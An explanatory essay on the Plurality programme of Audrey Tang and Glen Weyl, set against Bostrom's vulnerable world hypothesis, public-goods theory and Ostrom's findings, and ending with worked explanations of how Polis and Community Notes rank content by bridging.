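# Plurality: collaborative technology as an alternative to centralised control and fragmentation

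## What is Plurality, and which dangers is it meant to avoid?

Plurality is a programme for building digital technology that helps people cooperate across their social differences. Its leading advocates are Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Glen Weyl, an economist who founded a research group on the subject at Microsoft. They think the best-known visions of the future offer a bad choice between a society run by a small elite with the help of powerful AI and one in which individuals and firms deal with one another by contract and leave whatever they dislike. As a third option, they propose new tools for discussion, voting and shared funding that would let large and divided populations govern themselves.

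Catastrophic risks are a hard test for Plurality. These are risks of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting collapse of institutions. A society without a central controller (one actor able to impose its decisions on all others) would have to cooperate to address risks that such a controller might address by command.

Weyl and Tang's 2024 book *Plurality* is the programme's main statement. They wrote it openly on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code, and released it into the public domain. Volunteers translated it into more than a dozen languages. Weyl and Tang acknowledge in *About the Authors* that dozens of contributors did most of the work. Microsoft's *Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory* calls it the first "democratically governed book". That description is generous, because the rules in Plurality's *About the project* let the community only advise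 on final decisions until the book went to print. Weyl and Tang planned to hand over control afterwards.

The chapter *What is ⿻?* briefly defines Plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference". The overlapping squares in the title stand for overlapping groups, and the Mandarin word *shuwei* in Tang's former job title means both "digital" and "plural". The definition rests on the claim that diversity, like fuel, can drive a society forward or blow it up, and that technology should be the engine that puts it to use.

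### The narrow corridor

In *A Widening Gulf*, their chapter on what they think is going wrong, Tang and Weyl draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe free societies as living in a "narrow corridor" between social collapse and authoritarianism.

Acemoglu and Robinson plot the power of the state against the power of civil society, as Songhori (2026) explains in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*. A state that is far more powerful than its society is despotic, as in China. Where the state barely exists, as in Somalia, nobody can reliably enforce a law. Liberty lasts only in the corridor between these extremes, where state and society check each other, and the corridor widens as both grow more powerful. MIT News reports that Acemoglu and Robinson place parts of Europe at the entrance to the corridor in 511, about 700 years before Magna Carta,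 when the Frankish king Clovis combined Roman state structures with Frankish norms and political institutions.

Tang and Weyl keep the two dangers from the original scheme but leave out most of the rest. They extend the danger from above to include companies as well as states, and they say little about the condition that liberty needs a strong state. This omission matters for catastrophic risk because it can make any powerful regulator look like a step toward despotism. The original scheme places a powerful regulator inside the corridor if society can hold it to account.

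They add that information technology is now narrowing the corridor from both sides, but no one has measured this well. Acemoglu and Robinson did not plot any country's path. Songhori had four language models score twelve countries for each decade up to 2020, and the United States and the United Kingdom both end up inside the corridor. These scores are weak evidence for or against the claim, however. For most countries, changes in the state-power scores show almost no correlation with an expert index, partly because that index covers only control of territory.

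### Threats from both sides

Tang and Weyl call the first group of threats "anti-social". In this group, social media, cryptography and some financial technology loosen the bonds and rules that hold a society together. The threats include loneliness, insecure work, political polarisation, and financial products that evade regulation, such as the housing finance behind the 2008 crisis and crypto speculation.

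They call the second group of threats "centralizing". Machine learning, large AI models and networked sensors let governments and a few companies watch people more closely, and let small teams of engineers set the rules of social life for billions. The two groups reinforce each other. Authoritarian governments use the disorder of social media to divide democracies, while the big platforms use AI to maximise engagement, which helps misinformation spread.

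The evidence for these dangers is uneven, and Tang and Weyl admit that they accept some broad complaints "even when they are imperfectly supported by the available evidence". On polarisation, for example, they mention the academic dispute over social media's role, and their footnote lists a study by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro which found that polarisation in the United States did not grow faster in the demographic groups that used the internet more.

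Democracies have neglected technology. In most rich democracies, public research spending has shrunk as a share of the economy, while China's has grown. Citizens still vote every few years under rules that have barely changed in a century. On the United Nations' 2022 index of online government, the United Arab Emirates came 13th and Canada 32nd. *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), a review by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes the resulting danger. Besides conflict and authoritarianism, Weyl fears stagnation, in which old-fashioned democracy stands still and loses out to more dynamic rivals.

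*A Widening Gulf* also makes a shakier argument about economic stagnation. American productivity grew about twice as fast in the middle of the twentieth century as before or since. Tang and Weyl blame the slowdown partly on a taste for automation and partly on faith in free markets, and they tie each to one of the rival ideologies they oppose. The claim about automation has some support, since Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that technology created far less new work for people during the slowdown than it had before, and displaced them slightly faster. But Tang and Weyl credit the great successes of the slowdown years (the personal computer, the internet, the smartphone) to a separate tradition, closer to their own. Their theory is hard to test if only failures can be attributed to the rival ideologies.

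### Three futures

Tang and Weyl take the names of the rival ideologies from an expansion of the computer game *Civilization VI*, which offers players Synthetic Technocracy, Corporate Libertarianism and Digital Democracy. They shorten the first two to Technocracy and Libertarianism, and Plurality is their version of the third.

Technocrats expect AI to outdo people at nearly everything and make goods cheap and plentiful. Because the gains may go mostly to whoever controls the AI, they usually propose a universal basic income. They also worry that AI could escape human control, so they want strong and often centralised control over who has access to it. Tang and Weyl associate technocracy with Sam Altman of OpenAI, the investor Reid Hoffman, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the company DeepMind and China's national AI plan. Buterin summarises technocracy as treating political input from anyone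 outside the elite as unimportant.

Libertarianism, as they use the term, is the view that cryptography and markets will replace politics. Founders would build new currencies, cities and communities, and the right to leave a bad one would protect ordinary people. The investor Peter Thiel is the central figure, and the main texts include *The Sovereign Individual* and Balaji Srinivasan's *The Network State*, a plan for online communities that later acquire territory.

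For digital democracy the models are Taiwan and Estonia, with *Star Trek* and Ursula Le Guin as the fiction.

### People as meeting points of groups

According to Tang and Weyl, libertarians and technocrats both see society as containing only separate individuals and one whole that they belong to. Libertarians give authority to the individuals, while technocrats give it to the whole. Weyl had set out his alternative two years before the book in *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022), which defines pluralism as a philosophy that "recognizes and fosters the flourishing of and cooperation between" diverse social and cultural groups. On this account, groups matter in themselves, and no single group, not even the nation or humanity, is the one that counts. Weyl adds that the set of groups must be free to change and that groups must answer to their members. He concedes that the position is "a bit vague".

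Plurality's theory of the person comes from Georg Simmel, a German sociologist who wrote around 1900. Plurality's *Connected Society* retells it. In a small village, people spend most of their lives among the same kin, and that one circle largely defines them. City dwellers work with one circle, worship with another and follow a football team with a third. The more circles a person belongs to, the less likely it is that anyone else belongs to exactly the same ones. Simmel thought this unique combination makes someone an individual. On his view, individuality grows out of group membership, whereas libertarians think it comes first.

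If Simmel is right, many modern institutions discard information. A passport ties a person only to a state. A title deed usually names one owner, although universities, federal research money and a global software industry helped raise the price of land in the San Francisco Bay Area, along with anything the homeowner did. Under one person, one vote, each vote counts the same wherever it comes from. Tang and Weyl grant that these simple rules spread for good reasons. Strangers could understand them quickly, and a pension office needs one clear list of who is entitled to what.

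Their remedy is to count the ties between people as well as the people. Weyl states one version of this as the principle that support from a range of groups should carry more weight than equally strong support from a narrow one. In a town with two factions of fifty voters, for example, one plan might win all fifty votes in the first faction and ten in the second, while another wins thirty in each. An ordinary count would tie them at sixty, but under Weyl's principle the second plan wins. Some of the voting rules in the book follow a similar idea. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) extends it to social networks, with a design that treats the health of social ties as something a platform should produce as well as use.

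An obvious worry is who decides which groups count. Weyl lists existing institutions that build groups into government, and some are discouraging examples. They include the chamber of industries that replaced parliament under Mussolini, and Lebanon's division of power by religion. Lebanon has been through a civil war and then a collapse that began in 2019, and it falls deep in the weak-state region of Songhori's models. Power-sharing may not have caused the war or the collapse, but recognising groups clearly does not guarantee that they can act together. Weyl demands that the list of groups keep changing, which resolves the worry only if somebody can change the list without conflict.

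### Buterin's assessment

Buterin is a friendly critic who invented one of the book's main funding mechanisms with Weyl and Zoë Hitzig and contributed a passage to the text. Even so, his review is the clearest account of how Plurality differs from related views.

He contrasts libertarian exit with Tang's practice of "fork and merge", in which volunteers in Taiwan build a better copy of a government website and the ministry adopts it if it catches on. People leave in a small way and bring the improvement back. Srinivasan would give people who want lab-grown meat their own city, whereas Tang and Weyl would ask how they and everyone else can stay in one society and keep cooperating on other things. Plurality also applies within each person, who can belong to several tribes at once and should be able to quit part of an arrangement without losing all of it.

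Plurality differs from nation-state democracy partly in how it counts votes, giving more weight to those from people who are independent of one another, and partly in scale. Buterin points out that two thirds of global inequality lies between countries, and that many digital public goods belong to no particular country. Tang and Weyl accept nation states but also address companies, platforms and transnational bodies, and they want these to allow for degrees of membership.

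Buterin's main complaint is that "the Plurality vibe" covers ideas that are only loosely related. Someone can believe that voting systems should give less weight to blocs of like-minded voters and still believe that great works of art come from a single mind. He attributes this partly to the number of authors. The principles can also support opposite answers to the same question. They could favour billionaires as a source of variety in a world of similar states, or active states as a source of variety in a world of similar billionaires. Buterin expects readers to choose according to how they already felt about each, and he recommends using Plurality alongside other frameworks. That seems right, and it means that each tool needs its own evidence, since the success of one is little reason to expect another to work.

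### Are the labels fair?

The typology is least fair to people who want tight control of AI because they fear it. In *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century* (2022), Weyl lists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known people warning about losing control of AI, as leading technocrats alongside Altman. He does caution that most people fall between his camps. The grouping also has some basis, since *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes Bostrom and Yudkowsky as tending to support centralised approaches to safety.

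Another name on Weyl's list, the blogger Scott Alexander, had already objected to the word "technocracy". Weyl's 2019 essay *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* used it in an older sense, for government by experts trained in formal methods. Alexander's reply, *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021), argued that the word combines several separate questions, including whether plans come from the top, whether experts or the public decide, and whether anyone consults the people affected. He gave the example of court-ordered school desegregation in the United States, which nine unelected judges imposed from the top and few people now regret. In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl replied that this example ignores decades of community activism. He also conceded that he knew too little about the views of Alexander's circle, and called his 2019 essay partly a criticism of his own earlier work.

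Alexander's point still holds under the changed definition. Government licensing of the largest AI training runs would be control from the top, but voters could demand it and a parliament could oversee it. Supporting it also doesn't commit anyone to a basic income or to a view about who should plan the economy. Nor does fearing AI make someone a technocrat, since Tang and Weyl fear it too. *A Widening Gulf* lists misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and bioweapons among the reasons social fragmentation is dangerous, and it criticises democratic governments for failing to plan for such risks.

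The Libertarian category is also loose. Weyl's 2022 list includes Senator Josh Hawley among the American politicians closest to it, but two years later the book cites him as an example of political hostility to the technology industry. The labels are useful as ideal types but often mislead as descriptions of particular people. Calling safety advocates technocrats also does not address whether they are right that some dangers need central control.

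### Coordination capacity

Tang and Weyl raise those dangers because they worry that society is losing its "sense-making and collective action capacity" just as destructive technology improves. We can call this coordination capacity. It has five parts, and the example of a cheap new method for making a deadly virus shows what each involves.

1. **Noticing the problem.** Somebody has to spot the method and understand what it could do, and the warning has to reach people who can act.
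2. **Agreeing on a response.** Biologists, equipment makers and the public have to settle on something, perhaps a rule that suppliers screen their orders.
3. **Binding members to it.** The rule has to hold for the supplier who voted against it and loses money by it.
4. **Checking compliance.** Others have to be able to find out whether that supplier really screens.
5. **Doing all this in time.** A good rule that arrives after the first release has failed.

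Strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. If one careless supplier can cause the disaster, near-unanimous agreement on the rule still leaves everyone at risk.

Most of the tools that Buterin describes for conversation and voting serve the second part, and to some extent the first. The third is harder. Replying to a worry about runaway growth, Buterin writes that if technology improves faster and faster, small leads turn into large ones and one entity naturally overtakes all the others. His remedy, which comes from Plurality, is to fund public goods democratically and let whoever builds something very powerful own only part of it. That could work if the rules are in force early. A company already far ahead would have strong reasons to refuse, and somebody would have to make it comply.

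## Why might catastrophic risks require a central controller?

A society without a central controller needs the cooperation of everyone who could do enormous harm, and some of them may refuse whatever the others offer. A company that won't share ownership of a powerful invention is one example. Nick Bostrom, whom Tang and Weyl count among the technocrats, based an argument on this problem five years before their book appeared. His argument is probably the most serious challenge to their hopes.

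In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have the weapons. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Keeping the method secret would fail because other physicists would discover it, and confiscating the world's glass would fail too. Eventually hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity. Bostrom thinks it was luck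 that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
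- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That share of the population is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

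He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation | A nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first survives | Global governance that can bind states |
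| 2b | A great many actors gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Rules that enough states adopt and enforce |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution and study before first use |

Type 1 is the hardest case for Plurality. Almost everyone already agrees that nobody should destroy a city, so better tools for reaching agreement would help little. The difficult part is restraining the few who disagree and checking what they do.

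A less divided society might contain fewer people who want to destroy it, but Bostrom thinks that halving their number would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would need one attacker, a hundred or a hundred thousand. If the number needed could fall anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, each about equally likely, then halving the number of potential attackers is a shift of only 0.3 orders of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or 5 to 10% of the range.

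Bostrom's general remedy is extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon" scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its output. A global authority would compel reluctant states to take part, and the vulnerable world hypothesis alone does not rule out one dominant superpower playing that role.

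He also thinks the system may have to exist before a discovery is made. The first attack could follow within hours or days, while governments have spent decades failing to agree on nuclear disarmament.

### The arithmetic of many actors

The risk of catastrophe grows with the number of actors able to cause one. Suppose that 100 independent actors each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that all of them avoid it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 63%. Over ten years, that chance exceeds 99.99%.

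Bostrom makes the same point without these figures. As the number of actors who could each act alone grows, the probability that somebody does so approaches 100%. Even halving the number of actors to 50 would leave a yearly risk of 39%. With all 100 actors, each one's risk would have to fall a hundredfold to bring the total down to 1%.

The sum assumes that the actors' failures are independent. If all 100 actors relied on the same safety method and could only fail together, the yearly risk would be 1%. Real cases fall somewhere between. A near miss by one actor might also frighten the others into taking more care, but Bostrom expects a successful attack to inspire imitators. The sum also assumes that no defence limits the damage from a failure, and that every actor poses the same risk. If most of the risk came from five reckless actors, the total would be no lower, but five actors would be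 much easier to watch than a hundred.

The 1% is only an illustration, and the combined risk depends heavily on it. At 0.01% per actor, the combined risk is about 1% a year.

The sum's most important omission is the risk from the controller itself. Suppose a controller reduces everyone else's combined risk to 1% a year, but has its own 2% yearly chance of becoming a permanent tyranny or making some other irreversible mistake. Over thirty years, the chance of disaster is about 60%, which is still far better than a 63% risk every year. But if the combined risk without a controller were only 1% a year, the chance of disaster over the same period would be about 26%, and adding the controller would make the world more dangerous. So the sum supports a controller only for someone who thinks the uncontrolled risk is high and the controller's own risk is low.

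Bostrom acknowledges this danger but says little about it because he considers it well known. A world government would be a single point of failure, since a regime captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused surveillance system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever took power next. In terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor, his remedy would greatly strengthen the state and leave society with few ways to check it. He does not say whether, overall, the protection would be worth the risk.

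Bostrom sketches some safeguards. Several independent parties might have to give permission before the system could operate. Or the system could send anonymised footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. These ideas are closer to Plurality than the label "technocrat" suggests, but he leaves open whether they would work in practice.

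### Weakest links, sums and best efforts

Economists sort such problems differently, by how individual contributions determine the amount of a public good. A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they help to provide it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other cases. For a weakest-link good, the amount available is the smallest contribution, and for a best-shot good it is the largest. If three people contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the community gets 16 units when contributions are summed, 2 when the good is weakest-link and 9 when it is best-shot.

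Reducing greenhouse gas emissions depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Protecting an island with a dyke depends on the weakest link, because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Discovering a vaccine depends mainly on the single best effort.

Hirshleifer found that free-riding should be mildest for weakest-link goods, such as a dyke around an island. An islander who skimps on one stretch cannot rely on a neighbour's higher stretch, and gets flooded along with everyone else. Free-riding should be worst for best-shot goods, where everyone can wait for somebody else to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* confirmed this pattern in the laboratory.

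This seems to contradict Bostrom, who is most pessimistic about weakest-link risks, where one careless or hostile actor is enough to harm everyone. But Hirshleifer's islanders all want to stay dry and can all help build the dyke. A weakest-link risk becomes much worse when somebody cannot help or wants the dyke to break. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* gives protection against aircraft hijacking as an example of a weakest-link good, and hijackers look for the airport with the worst security.

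The eradication of smallpox shows what cooperation can achieve when the main obstacle is a lack of capacity. The disease had to be eliminated in every country, without a world government to enforce this. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) estimates that the benefits were more than 400 times the costs, so in theory no country should have tried to free-ride. But some countries couldn't eliminate the disease on their own, and it was hard to raise money to help them. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, donors gave only $98 million, while the countries where smallpox was endemic paid $200 million. Success may also have depended on a break in Sudan's civil war, which the World Health Organization had no power to arrange. Barrett concludes that eradication was not inevitable. The campaign had to overcome poverty, war and neglect, but nobody was trying to spread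 the disease.

The kind of good also affects which institutions can help. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett argues that treaties suit goods that depend on the sum of efforts. They are less suitable for weakest-link goods, which need every country to take part, because countries can decline to join. For best-effort goods, one country may pay for everyone if its own benefit exceeds the cost, as it did for the United States with polio vaccines. Even when the weakest link is a hostile actor, a vaccine developed by one laboratory could limit the harm that actor can do.

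Countries must also enforce their agreements themselves. A threatened punishment must hurt the offender, and the countries that threaten it must be better off if they carry it out. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each threaten to resume polluting if the other does. Among many countries, carrying out the same threat would mostly harm those who made it, so the threat becomes less credible as the number of countries grows. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, other countries went ahead anyway. Barrett (1999) had already warned that a decentralised international system may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for everyone. But he does not think a world government would clearly be better, because peoples want different things and there is no ideal way to combine their wishes.

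### Ostrom's evidence for many centres

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, gathered the best evidence that people can solve such problems without a single authority. She studied polycentric systems, in which many formally independent bodies make decisions, compete and cooperate. In the 1970s, her team compared American police forces and found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods, but some supporting services, such as crime laboratories, worked better with only a few providers.

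She also tested cooperation in the laboratory. Groups of eight people could invest tokens in a shared resource that paid less when they overused it. Standard theory predicted that each group would invest a total of 64 tokens, although investing 36 would have earned them the most. Without communication, they invested even more than 64. When they could talk face to face, they did much better, although nothing enforced their promises. Groups that also chose to set up their own fines earned about 90% of the best possible return.

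A later experiment in Colombian villages let some villagers talk to each other and put others under an outside rule, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. Those under the rule overused the resource more than those who could talk. In Nepal, farmers generally ran irrigation systems better than the government did.

Ostrom looked for specific rules that explained success and found none that worked everywhere. She did find eight broader design principles that lasting institutions tended to share:

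1. Clear boundaries mark out the resource and its users.
2. Rules fit local conditions, and costs are in proportion to benefits.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders.
6. People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make rules.
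8. Larger systems have several layers, one nested inside another.

A later review of more than 100 studies found that two thirds supported these principles. But several of the principles fit catastrophic risks badly. Small first penalties make sense when a farmer takes too much water, but not when a first offence could kill millions. Villagers know who uses their forest, but anyone might use a cheap biological weapon. The seventh principle relies on a government in the background, and nested layers end at the global level, where no body can reliably compel states. Ostrom's communities could also make mistakes and try again, which may be impossible after a catastrophe. Monitoring by peers probably transfers best, since a biologist may notice a colleague's strange experiment long before an inspector would.

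### Resilience instead of control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policy should focus on resilience rather than on limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Resilience is a society's capacity to deal with harm, which includes preparing in ways that make harm less likely as well as recovering afterwards.

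Critics of restricting access to AI argue that the restrictions would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the costs keep falling. Enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Restricting access would also create single points of failure. If most applications relied on a few models, one flaw could affect all of them, and the strategy could collapse if somebody stole a model.

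They would place defences where attacks happen. An AI model has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud. Against biological weapons, they favour restricting dangerous materials and screening orders for them. They also want several regulators instead of one.

In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and they worked as well as they did because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. Restrictions would therefore give defenders a few months, which they should use to prepare.

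Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of estimate behind the 63% figure. They say that AI risk has no useful set of past cases and no precise model from which to calculate a probability. This is a good reason to distrust the 1% estimate, but it does not show that the true figure is lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience depends less on AI being "normal" than their title suggests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects that premise but accepts that their policies may be right, because defenders must keep up with attackers. The case is weakest for harms that leave little chance to recover. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year, a single release of which could kill billions. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some of their proposals, such as open models and competing regulators, could make a superintelligent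 AI harder to control. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

Bostrom recommends tracking biological materials and equipment, checking customers, and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar checks. They disagree with Bostrom about technologies for which no such checkpoint exists, like the imaginary bomb made of glass and metal. Bostrom thinks the world may need a controller before anyone discovers such a technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that such uncertain dangers justify drastic restrictions on freedom.

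Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience requires many decision makers to work together. They say the United States government does this badly, which is partly why unilateral action by the executive looks attractive. Hospitals, laboratories, suppliers and several levels of government would all have to act, and many would have to pay for protection that mostly benefits others.

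## How do Polis and Community Notes find agreement between opposed groups?

Hospitals, laboratories and suppliers that have to act together need measures they can all accept. A majority vote is a poor way to find these, because one large group can win it alone. Tang and Weyl favour bridging, which means ranking statements or content by support from groups that usually disagree, instead of by total support. Polis and Community Notes have both used bridging on a large scale. Polis, an open-source program for online consultations, uses it to rank opinions about a policy question. Community Notes uses it to select the corrections that appear under misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter).

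### How Polis ranks opinions

In Polis, an organiser sets a topic and participants write short statements about it. Participants see one another's statements one at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can't argue back and forth because Polis doesn't allow replies, so someone who dislikes a statement can only vote against it or write a separate one.

Taiwan first tried this nationally in August 2015, in a consultation on the ride-hailing company Uber, according to *vTaiwan* by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that runs Polis. The original instructions appear in *UberX 自用車載客*, a reanalysis that keeps the poll's Chinese title. They asked people to begin with "I feel", to put separate feelings in separate statements and not to ask questions. They also said the aim was to find different groups and the opinions they shared, not to count heads.

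Polis then processes the votes in four steps, the first three of which Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, describe:

1. It puts the votes in a table (a matrix) with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Nobody votes on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. It looks for the directions in which participants differ most and keeps the top two, a method known as principal component analysis. This gives a flat map on which people who vote alike sit close together.
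3. It divides the map into opinion groups by k-means clustering. The algorithm places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. It scores each statement by its support across the groups.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the score. For each group, Polis calculates (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2) to estimate the chance that a random member agrees, then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted.

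Suppose that there are two groups, of 100 and 20 people, and that everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 20 | Total | Polis score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement A | 95 | 4 | 99 | 96/102 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Statement B | 70 | 15 | 85 | 71/102 × 16/22 ≈ 0.51 |

Statement A has more supporters, but statement B wins on bridging because most people in both groups accept it.

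Multiplying the estimates gives even a small group nearly a veto. If all 100 members of the large group backed a statement and all 20 members of the small one opposed it, the score would be only 0.05. The Computational Democracy Project intends this as protection against the tyranny of the majority. But if the 20 were suppliers of synthetic DNA who would lose money by screening their customers, a screening rule that everyone else wanted would fall to the bottom of the list. A government could still adopt the rule, but the ranking would not help it do so.

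### What the ranking leaves out

The score also depends on how the algorithm draws the groups. Suppose votes on other statements led it to split the same 120 people into two groups of 60, one of which contained all 20 members of the old small group. If each statement's supporters in the old large group were divided proportionally between the new groups, statement A would have 42 votes in the group with those 20 members and 57 in the other, while statement B would have 43 and 42. A's score would rise to 0.65 and B's would fall to 0.49, so A would win even though nobody had changed their vote on either statement.

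The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to find the groups. Blair and colleagues propose to avoid relying on a single division. To score a statement, they treat each of the other statements as a possible dividing line, check how well the scored statement does on both sides of each line, and average the results. One version amounts to adding up how often each pair of people who approve a statement disagree about everything else. In tests on French election surveys and a Polis conversation, rankings of this kind were more robust to missing votes than Polis's own.

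Even with fixed groups, bridging can be defined in more than one way. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. If 60 people support a statement across groups of 70 and 30, its Remesh score is highest when 42 supporters are in the large group and 18 are in the small one, or 60% of each. If we ignore small corrections to the Polis formula, its Polis score is highest with 30 supporters in each group, which is everyone in the small group but only 43% of the large one. A statement can therefore score well on Polis without the support of most of the larger group.

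The Uber reanalysis lets readers apply 17 selection rules to the poll's 197 comments. It measures each selection's popularity (the total number of positive votes) and its inclusion (the share of participants who like at least one selected comment). Different rules favour different participants' views, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone has to choose three of five comments for a report. Of 100 participants, 60 like comments 1, 2 and 3, and the other 40 like comment 4. Comment 5 appeals to 30 of the 60 and 24 of the 40.

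- Approval voting selects the comments with the most support, which are 1, 2 and 3. Popularity is as high as possible, but 40 people find nothing they like.
- The Chamberlin–Courant rule includes as many people as possible, so it selects comment 4 and at least one of the majority's comments. Everyone then likes something in the report.
- Polis's score puts comment 5 first, at about 0.30. The other four all score about 0.02.

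A minister who read only comment 5 would learn where the two sides overlap, but not what either side most wants. This is the best reason to worry that bridging hides deep conflict. Polis partly remedies this by letting participants see the statements most typical of each group, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains. The remedy fails if the report includes only the points of agreement.

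Bridging may also favour bland statements. In the earlier example, if 98 of the 100 and 19 of the 20 agreed that passengers should be safe, that statement would score 0.88, well above statement B. The formula does not measure whether a statement would help settle a disagreement. Organisers can ask for concrete proposals, but the quality of the result then depends on the organisers as well as the algorithm.

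### How Community Notes chooses corrections

Blandness is less of a problem on Community Notes, because a note has to add something to a particular post. Volunteers write the notes, and others rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021. It initially used majority rule, then switched to bridging on 28 February 2022.

Instead of sorting people into groups, the algorithm gives every rater and every note a position on a single line of viewpoints. It works out these positions from past ratings alone, without asking anyone about their politics. It then predicts each rating as follows:

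predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general mean measures the overall tendency to call notes helpful, and the rater term measures how lenient that rater is. The product of the rater's and note's viewpoints is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other three, and it matters most in deciding whether to display the note.

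The algorithm chooses all these values together so that its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, explain that the penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints. The algorithm therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to shared viewpoints before it attributes any to the note itself.

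A simple example leaves out the penalties and assumes that the general mean is 0.2, that all raters are equally lenient, and that each rater is at either +1 or −1 on the line. If every rater at +1 calls a note helpful (1) and every rater at −1 calls it unhelpful (0), the note term is 0.3 and the note viewpoint is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. These values stay the same even if 90% of the raters are at +1. If another note gets an average rating of 0.8 from each side, its viewpoint is 0 and its note term is 0.6.

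X displays a note if its term reaches about 0.40. The first note fails despite a 90% majority, and the second passes. The note's own viewpoint must also lie within 0.5 of the centre, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A note also needs at least five ratings. Under rules that X updated in March 2025, it waits at least 30 minutes before it can appear, and up to three hours if a separate model predicts that its support will not last. Scoring continues after a note appears, so it can disappear again.

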